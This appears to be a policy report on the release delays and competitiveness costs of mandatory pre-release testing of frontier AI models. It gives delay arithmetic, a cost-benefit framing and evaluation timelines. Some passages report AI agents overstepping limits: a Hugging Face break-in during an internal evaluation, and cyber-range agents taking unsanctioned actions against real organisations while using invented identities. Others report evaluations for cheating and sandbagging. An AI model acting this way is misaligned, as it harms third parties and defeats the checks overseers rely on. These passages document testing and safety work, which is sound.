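# Release delay and competitiveness costs of mandatory AI testing

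## What pre-release testing is and what the law now requires

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it outside the company. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. US state laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state and federal proposals. Developers already test such models, and government institutes in Washington and London test some of them with the developers' consent. People disagree about whether the law should require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model.

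Opponents of such a law argue that a new model can lose its edge within months, so an American company that has to wait even a few weeks might lose customers and give foreign laboratories time to catch up. When the Trump administration began limiting releases in June 2026, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk-intelligence firm, warned that the limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on when in the release process the testing happens.

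### From training to public release

A model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, goes through a fairly standard process before its announcement. In pre-training, the developer trains the model for weeks or months on an enormous body of text and other data. The resulting model has broad knowledge but behaves poorly as a product. In post-training, the developer adjusts it with worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks until it follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses certain requests. This produces a series of versions, and staff usually start using the better ones internally, mainly for programming, well before any customer sees them.

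Safety testing overlaps with these steps. The main test is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Much of the labour goes into elicitation, which means prompting the model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it to bring out its full abilities, because a capable model with a bad prompt and no tools can look harmless. The developer then decides which safeguards to add, gives the model to a few outside partners, and later opens it to the public. Widening access in steps like this is called a staged release.

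OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the model to government-approved customers. OpenAI complied, but objected to the practice as a long-term default and said it expected broader availability within weeks. Anthropic had already launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company took both offline. Two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

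A government can step in after a model's public release, before it, or even before the developer uses the model internally. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, one of several bills now in Congress, would have government evaluators test a model before the developer deploys it internally. An incident in July supports testing that early. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation of a model OpenAI had not released, so a checkpoint at public release would have come too late to prevent it.

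### Who does the testing

Developers do most pre-release testing. They have full access to the model, know its history, and can start testing on the earliest versions. But they are also evaluating their own work while preparing to launch it by a planned date.

Outside evaluators are meant to correct for that. The best known is METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research in London looks for deceptive behaviour. But the large companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them altogether, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that such groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government tester, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,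 CISA Resources*.

In the US, the government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It reviews models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and, as CNA reported in May 2026, more recently with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The first two agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That budget matters for any proposal to route every frontier release through a government office, because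 a short-staffed office reviews models slowly.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. It also needs developers' consent to test their models. Its director told a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds that Anthropic had not provided Mythos 5.1. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped this request.

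### When a test holds up a release

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer may decline the test or release the model before the testers have finished. A law can make testing compulsory without affecting the launch date, for instance by requiring a yearly audit scheduled independently of releases. A gating requirement is stricter because it bars the developer from releasing the model until a test or review is finished or a deadline has passed. The competitiveness argument applies mainly to gating requirements, since a yearly audit takes staff time and money but does not delay release.

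Even a gating requirement need not delay anything. Release delay is the number of days between the date on which a model would have come out without the requirement and the date on which it comes out under it. Testing adds to that number only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the release date. In the simplest case:

delay = the larger of zero and (day testing starts + days testing takes − day everything else is ready)

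Suppose a developer has a near-final version of a model on day 0, and its servers, safeguards and documentation will be ready on day 40. If testers get the model on day 5 and need 30 days, they finish on day 35 and the launch goes ahead on time. But if the law requires testing the exact version that will go on sale, and the developer settles on that version only on day 25, the same 30 days of testing end on day 55 and the release is 15 days late.

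The stricter rule exists because further post-training or better tools can give a model abilities that an earlier version lacked, so a result from day 5 may no longer hold on day 40. Much of the practical disagreement about testing rules is over how to weigh a current result against an early start.

The delay is harder to calculate in real cases for two reasons. First, if the testers find something dangerous, the developer needs time to fix it and test again. It is debatable whether the requirement caused that extra delay, because a careful developer would have taken the time anyway. Second, the total depends on whether reviews happen one after another or at the same time. If the US government had kept its rule that American officials go first, a 30-day American review followed by a 20-day British one would have taken 50 days, whereas the two take 30 days when they run at the same time.

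### The law in December 2026

No federal statute requires anyone to test a frontier model before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, stresses that section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate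 them, and the European Commission can run its own evaluations and restrict a model's access to the market. None of these laws requires an official's approval before a routine launch.

The autumn brought new company commitments but no new federal law. On September 29 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on December 3 the signers were given until the end of the month to hire an external auditor and until January 31, 2027, to have minimum internal standards in place.

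Sources disagree about whether federal review is voluntary in practice. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also describes a de facto licensing system, whose coverage outsiders cannot determine. The White House disputes this. An official said in July that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Unnamed sources in the same report claimed that the government had begun choosing who gets early access.

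The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because the administration used export controls in June to get Anthropic's models taken offline. Just Security argued that month that the courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no statute behind it. That is probably right, but the administration did not need such a scheme. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* quotes a senior official, Emil Michael, as saying that the administration would likely use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A developer may lawfully refuse a review, but it has to consider how the administration might respond. The alternative to a statutory gate in 2026 is therefore an informal one with no published criteria, so comparing a statute with unrestricted release would overstate the delay it adds.

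### The bills, and the Congress that will inherit them

Several pending bills would create a formal check before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, as it would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act draft, from two House Democrats and a Republican, would require models to meet government safety standards and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate this draft the strongest of the current proposals but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require a review by the National Security Agency with a fixed deadline. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on independent auditors, with a power to block dangerous models as a fallback.

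Industry does not oppose all of this. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include pre-deployment evaluation gates (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November midterms.

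That improves the chance of a vote more than the chance that a bill becomes law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Trump opposes binding AI regulation. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard without weakening the rules, but that popular measures and provisions attached to bills Congress has to pass have a better chance. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in the new Congress's first month, most of it would not apply until mid-2028.

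### Which rivals the argument has in mind

An American testing requirement would not bind Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, which has its own security assessment. It might bind them when they sell in the United States, depending on how it is drafted, but many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A rule about release is hard to apply to a file that is already on servers around the world. Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar such models from government devices, but private American buyers could still use them.

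Large developers can also complain that domestic competitors small enough to be exempt from testing would launch while they wait. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has the opposite fear, that big companies will use safety rules as a "moat" against newcomers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May that mandatory screening should cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, uses the same two amounts but applies only where a system meets both tests, so it would leave out a company with an expensive model and few customers. A firm that spends less than $100 million a year on computing is probably not training a frontier model, so the complaint about small domestic competitors is weaker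 than the one about Chinese competitors.

The last group is developers in third countries, such as Mistral in France. An American testing requirement would apply to them only in the American market, and European developers are already subject to the AI Act. When opponents of testing say that "rivals" will catch up, they nearly always mean China.

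## The argument against a testing requirement, premise by premise

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order that, according to Lawfare, would have set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He worried that the order "could have been a blocker" (Görgen, 2026, Tech Policy Press).

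That is the competitiveness argument in its shortest form, and it skips some steps. Trump said that the United States is ahead, for example, but a country that is far ahead can afford to wait a few weeks, so the argument also needs the lead to be narrow. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Required testing adds time that would not otherwise pass before release.
2. That time is costly to the developer and to the people who would have used the model.
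3. Rivals do not bear the same delay.
4. The lead over those rivals is small enough for the delay to matter.
5. What is lost outweighs the harm that testing prevents.

If all five hold, the government should not require testing before release.

Opponents of a requirement can give a reasonable argument for each premise. Testers want the finished model, which the developer has every reason to sell at once. Something better will soon replace it, so a month's delay takes up a large share of its useful life. Congress cannot make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek wait. Customers can switch suppliers, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. The disaster that testers hope to prevent may never happen, or it may happen anyway through a foreign model that no American official examined.

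### What would have to be true

Researchers can measure some of this. Nobody can observe when a model would have come out without the rule, but a developer's internal schedule gives a fair estimate of the added time. Developers can also estimate lost sales. The loss to users is harder to estimate because it depends on what they would have done with the new model and how well the old one serves them in the meantime. Whether rivals face a similar delay is also a factual question, though a murky one, and the answer depends on foreign law and how strictly officials apply it.

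The premise about the lead depends partly on measurement and partly on judgment. Analysts can compare American and Chinese models on the same tests and express the difference in months. Whether that lead is small enough for a delay to matter is a judgment, because it depends on what a country gains by being ahead. The last premise is almost entirely a matter of judgment, because it requires weighing a commercial loss against the probability of a disaster that has not happened yet.

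The conclusion fails if any of the five premises is false. If testing finishes while other release work is still under way, it doesn't delay the release. If the delay does little harm, there is little to object to. If Chinese developers wait just as long, testing doesn't change who is ahead. If the American lead is two years, a one-month delay barely reduces it. And if testing prevents more harm than the delay causes, the delay is worthwhile even if the other four premises are true.

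A narrower objection doesn't depend on the premises about rivals and the lead. Someone could argue that testing wastes more than it saves even if no other country, including China, had AI. This is an ordinary cost-benefit complaint, like those people make about building permits, and it might be right.

The argument is also weaker than it sounds because all five premises must be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. The joint probability is probably somewhat higher because the premises are linked: a longer delay costs more and is also more likely to affect the lead. But confidence in one premise, usually that China is close behind, doesn't establish the other four.

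### Who makes the argument

Some people have made this argument specifically against pre-release review. In early May 2026, after the New York Times reported that Trump was considering a government veto over new models, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), objected that requiring official approval "has held back promising medicines" at the FDA and would do the same to AI. On June 1 the newspaper ran a second piece, *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), which praised Trump for declining to sign the May order and rejected the idea that frontier AI needs a "federal checkpoint". Both pieces rely on the premise that review takes time. The May piece also warns of losing the lead to China, but it ties that risk to conflicting state laws.

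*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) connects testing and China more directly. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, recalls that within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump saw the requirement as a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China. The order fits the argument poorly, though, because a duty to share test results is not a gating requirement.

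Many of the best-known warnings about China concern regulation other than mandatory testing. In June 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", but she was talking about fifty different state laws. She was co-sponsoring a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre, and have it evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, said in 2025 that a patchwork of state rules would "kneecap" American competition with China. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, gave a House subcommittee a similar warning about state laws that September. A 2025 paper from the Senate Commerce Committee said that the United States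 "must beat China in the AI race" and attacked European "command-and-control" policies in general.

These statements give limited support to the case against a federal test. Complying with different rules in fifty states adds costs for a company, and a single national review could reduce them if it replaced the state rules. NetChoice has also made the argument about competition between states instead of competition with China. In testimony against a Tennessee bill on safety plans, outside audits and risk disclosures, it predicted that the burden would push investment out of the state (NetChoice, 2026), although most of those duties would not delay a launch.

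Two other objections are often made alongside the competitiveness argument but should be kept separate from it. A July post from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA-style body for AI would probably punish companies that the government dislikes. That would be a serious fault even if China had no AI industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told a reporter that government approval would create "a false sense of security", because laboratory tests can reveal only a limited amount about a general-purpose technology (the advocacy group Encode reproduces the article). His objection bears on how much harm testing prevents, and so on the fifth premise, but it doesn't depend on a rival either.

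### Who rejects it, and where

Opponents of the argument dispute different premises, and some don't say which. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters on September 15 that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan had said much the same in June, when she promised a framework that would not smother American innovation. Both politicians deny that safety rules must make the country lose its lead. Neither says which premise is false, so their remarks are better evidence of political support than rebuttals.

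Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, challenges the premise about added time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and that it would be "insane" not to. If so, a legal duty to do the same tests adds few days or none. But Mowshowitz also doubts that the existing tests have "teeth", which is awkward for supporters of a requirement, because a law that merely repeats those tests will prevent little harm. Stricter tests might prevent more, but they are also more likely to take extra time. Both sides need to measure a requirement's effects against the testing that developers would do anyway.

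The premise that rivals bear no delay can be challenged on the facts. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* stresses that China has built an extensive framework for regulating AI risks. Other critics accept that Chinese developers would not wait but deny that they would catch up. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that Chinese laboratories gain a good deal from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. If American models come out later, Chinese laboratories also get new material later. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a similar argument, that regulating American companies could slow China's progress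 because it depends on theirs.

Most lawmakers who want mandatory testing dispute the final weighing, arguing in effect that the harm from unsafe AI is large enough to justify some cost. Josh Gottheimer, whose American AI Security Act would require national-security reviews, said in September that he wanted to "win the race the right way", not to stop AI or stifle innovation, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A year earlier the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed requiring developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a frontier model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Hawley as saying that national security must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal as saying that companies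 had "rushed to market" with unsafe products.

Daniel Ho of Stanford, whom Biometric Update also quotes, shares some of Chilson's scepticism. He calls pre-deployment testing important but "not enough", and he and two colleagues wrote in 2025 that it cannot identify every risk. Chilson sees these limits as a reason not to require approval, while Ho sees them as a reason to add a reporting system for problems that appear after release. Ho has the stronger argument if a test catches even a modest share of very large harms, but only if companies keep monitoring their models after officials clear them.

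### A late release or a slower pace

A testing requirement can cause a shift, in which every release is late by the same amount, or a slowdown, in which each release is later than the one before. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and each review takes 30 days. If the developer's staff keep working on the next model during the review, every release comes 30 days late. If they wait for the review to end, each cycle takes 120 days instead of 90, so the first release comes 30 days late, the second 60 days late, and so on.

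| Model | Release day with no review | Release day if work continues | Release day if work waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 120 (30 days late) | 120 (30 days late) |
| Second | 180 | 210 (30 days late) | 240 (60 days late) |
| Third | 270 | 300 (30 days late) | 360 (90 days late) |
| Fourth | 360 | 390 (30 days late) | 480 (120 days late) |

In general, if T is the number of days needed to build a model, R the length of the review and n the model's place in the series:

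release day in a shift = n × T + R

release day in a slowdown = n × (T + R)

The delay is therefore R in a shift, where the developer still releases about four models a year, and n × R in a slowdown, where it releases about three.

Whether a review causes a shift or a slowdown matters a great deal to the premise about the lead. Suppose the United States has a 210-day lead over a rival whose pace does not depend on American releases. A shift would cut the lead to 180 days and leave it there. A slowdown would take off another 30 days with every model, so the lead would be gone by the seventh, on day 840. Someone who fears that a 30-day review will let China overtake the United States is usually picturing a slowdown, whether or not they say so.

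A review at the point of public release resembles the shift, because the developer can still train its next model and use the finished one in-house to help build it. ChinaTalk likewise says that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research slow the growth of capabilities, while rules that make companies hold back finished models do not. Anthropic's recent record is consistent with this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, then released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. A shift can therefore set a developer back against its competitors, but the four-month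 wait did not stop Anthropic from producing new models.

A rule comes closer to causing a slowdown when it applies to a company's internal work. Amodei proposed several such rules in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. If a developer had to finish an assessment before starting to train, and had nothing useful to do in the meantime, the days would add up as in the last column of the table.

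Real cases mostly fall in between, because some work always goes on. Let f be the share of progress on the next model that stops during a review. The delay is then:

delay of model n = R + (n − 1) × f × R

This is the shift when f is zero and the slowdown when f is one. How much AI already contributes to AI research helps determine f for internal-use rules. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* cites a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Removing all AI help during a review would roughly halve progress, so f would be about 0.5 and the fourth model in the example would come 75 days late. A ban on the newest model alone would slow progress much less, since staff would go back to the previous one. If f were 0.1, the fourth model would be 39 days late.

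More elaborate models of internal waiting periods support the same conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is two to three times the length of the wait, far less than a full 60 days for every new model, because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly worse. Both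 estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain.

Even postponing a training run may slow a company less than expected. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but its research continued in the meantime. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. OpenAI came nearer to a true slowdown in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is evidence about the effects of stopping work, which a review at release would not require.

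The same distinction applies to Chinese reactions. In early December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the American calls to slow frontier development, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount". This is good evidence that China would not match a unilateral American slowdown, but weak evidence of how it would respond to release tests. Another speaker, Gong Ke, pointed to civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist.

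A release review can still fall further and further behind if the government has too few reviewers. For example, five developers that each finish a model every 90 days could together submit one every 18 days. A single team that reviews one model at a time and takes 30 days on each would fall another 12 days behind with every arrival. The first model would wait 30 days, and the twentieth, arriving on day 360, would wait 258 days. With two such teams, no queue would form and every model would wait 30 days. Developers would keep building in either case, but with only one team their customers would see the same growing delays as in a slowdown.

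### When testing is worth the delay

The fifth premise sets what a delay costs against what testing prevents, and simple arithmetic shows where the balance lies. Testing pays if:

p × r × H > D × c

Here p is the chance that an untested release causes the harm, r is the share of that chance that testing removes, and H is the size of the harm in dollars. D is the number of days of delay, and c is the cost of each day. Where developers already test voluntarily, p should be the chance that remains after their own tests, and r should be the share of that remaining chance that the requirement removes.

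Suppose, using invented figures, that a day of delay costs $50 million, the delay is 30 days and the harm would be $100 billion. The delay then costs $1.5 billion, and testing is worth its cost if p × r exceeds 1.5%, where p is the risk of the harm and r is the share of that risk that testing removes. If testing removes half of the risk, the risk has to be above 3%. If testing removes only a tenth, the risk has to be above 15%, and a supporter of the rule would need much stronger evidence that the model is dangerous.

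The result is sensitive to each number. If testing runs alongside other preparations and D is zero, almost any reduction in risk justifies it, leaving aside the expense of the tests. If the rule causes a slowdown, D grows with every model. The fourth model in the table is 120 days late, which costs $6 billion at the same daily rate, so p × r would have to exceed 6%. Chilson's worry about false security also fits the formula, because a company that relaxes its monitoring after an official clears a model lowers r, and could in principle push it below zero.

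The value of p also depends on which models are tested. It may be tiny when averaged over every frontier release, but it could be far higher among models that have already crossed a dangerous threshold. Just Security credits the June executive order with laying the groundwork for a benchmark that could detect such a crossing in cybersecurity. A draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October goes further. It would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. With the invented figures, a 30-day wait costs more than $1 billion, so preventing damage of that size would not justify the wait even if the damage were certain. Including deaths and injuries, or using a larger H, would change the answer.

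The formula has three important gaps. One is that it adds up costs and harms without accounting for who bears them. The developer and its customers pay for the delay, while the victims of an attack may have had nothing to do with either, as with Hugging Face in July. A developer would count only the part of the harm that it expects to pay for. If that were a tenth, p × r would have to exceed 15% before testing made commercial sense, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. This is one reason to doubt that liability law can replace a testing requirement, and Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion because "the incentives do not line up".

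The developer's own share of the daily cost of delay also affects how large a penalty has to be. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million per day of violation, which Biometric Update describes as high enough to deter even the largest companies. If the developer's share were close to $50 million a day, a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the minimum fine.

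The formula also treats every harm as something money could compensate for. A developer can usually recover from a late launch, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall downloaded model weights. There is a strong case for paying more than the expected loss to avoid irreversible harms like these. They also make H very hard to estimate. Suppose that the harm, if it happens, has a 99% chance of being $10 billion and a 1% chance of being $10 trillion. The average is about $110 billion, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the $10 trillion case, so two careful people who disagree only about that 1% can reach opposite verdicts on the same test.

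The remaining gap favours the opponents of testing. The cost c covers lost sales and lost usefulness, but the value of leading the world in AI does not show up in anybody's revenue. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote on September 21, and if he is right, even a slightly higher chance of losing is expensive. To include this, let V be the value of keeping the lead and q the amount by which the delay raises the chance of losing it:

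p × r × H > D × c + q × V

If V is $10 trillion, another invented figure, and q is 0.1%, the strategic term adds $10 billion and raises the threshold for p × r from 1.5% to 11.5%. An opponent of testing can concede that the ordinary costs are small and still win the argument, provided q is not zero.

The argument then depends on q, which combines the premises about rivals and the size of the lead. If a 30-day shift has no effect on who is ahead, the argument fails however large V is. If later American releases leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy, as ChinaTalk expects, q could be negative, and a high V would then be a reason to test.

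## How long dangerous-capability testing takes

Whether required testing delays a release depends first on how long the tests take, which varies widely. METR, a California nonprofit, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on a coding model ten days after first getting access to it in November 2025. A laboratory trial that began in June 2025 took nearly eight months to produce published results.

Some of the work comes before any model arrives. Testers write questions, build simulated computer networks and measure how long people need for each task, and they can use all of this again on later models. The work that each new model requires comes down to:

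days = setting up + running the tests + checking the results + writing them up

More computers make tests faster to run, and more staff or better software makes the results faster to check. Neither helps much when a test requires human volunteers to learn a skill over several weeks.

### Question sets and expert red-teaming

The quickest tests are sets of questions that software marks automatically. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the method in 2024 as asking a model hundreds of questions. If a tester asks 500 questions ten times each and the model takes a minute per answer, 50 copies of the model running at once would finish in under two hours. Trying different prompts and tools takes longer, so a few days is a reasonable estimate for the whole exercise.

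High scores are harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already beat experts on biology benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But those benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner could do the work in a lab.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous help out of a model, often in ways that nobody thought to include in a question set. Companies now need a wider mix of people for this. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that Microsoft's AI red team consisted of its founder and a few security and machine-learning specialists in 2019, and now also draws on experts in psychology, linguistics and bioweapons. Testers have published few figures on how long this work takes. As a rough guide, 600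 hours of it would take 20 experts less than a week and five experts three weeks, so the duration depends heavily on how many suitable people are available at short notice.

### Long agent tasks

METR's main test gives an AI agent over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a full day. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

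Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures human working time. A model with an 11-hour horizon therefore does not necessarily run for 11 hours.

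METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives an unusually exact timeline. METR received an early version on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the November 7 version was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and still sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

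A prepared evaluator can run a large set of agent tasks in a few days. METR had its agents attempt 170 tasks, with a limit of 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and screened 385 of the runs for cheating. Software flagged 27 runs, and staff reviewed those by hand and confirmed cheating in 14.

But METR asked only whether this model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5 with respect to two dangers: AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and surviving on their own outside human control. It didn't assess misuse, biological or chemical weapons, persuasion or the model's alignment. For infrastructure reasons, it could not run OpenAI's own Codex software on the same set of tasks as its main test. It also took several of OpenAI's statements on trust, including that nobody had deliberately suppressed the relevant abilities.

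### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must complete an attack, for example by finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026 AISI compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities.

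According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On July 28 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour.

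According to Cyber Daily, AISI published its account on August 4, which was a week after the discovery. In that week its staff scanned the transcripts with software and had experts analyse them by hand. They found, among other things, that AISI had misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. On October 23, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The runs took days, a reliable description took a week, and an explanation took about twelve weeks. Because AISI was comparing two test environments, not reviewing a model awaiting release, this is better evidence of how quickly tests can be run and checked than of how long a full cyber evaluation takes.

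### Behaviour, alignment and safeguards

Tests of behaviour look for what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 included tests for cheating, the ability to sabotage work and awareness of being tested. One common check is for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of this, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. They found no explicit sandbagging. Some of the transcripts came from partly trained versions of the model, so some of this work could start before the final version was ready.

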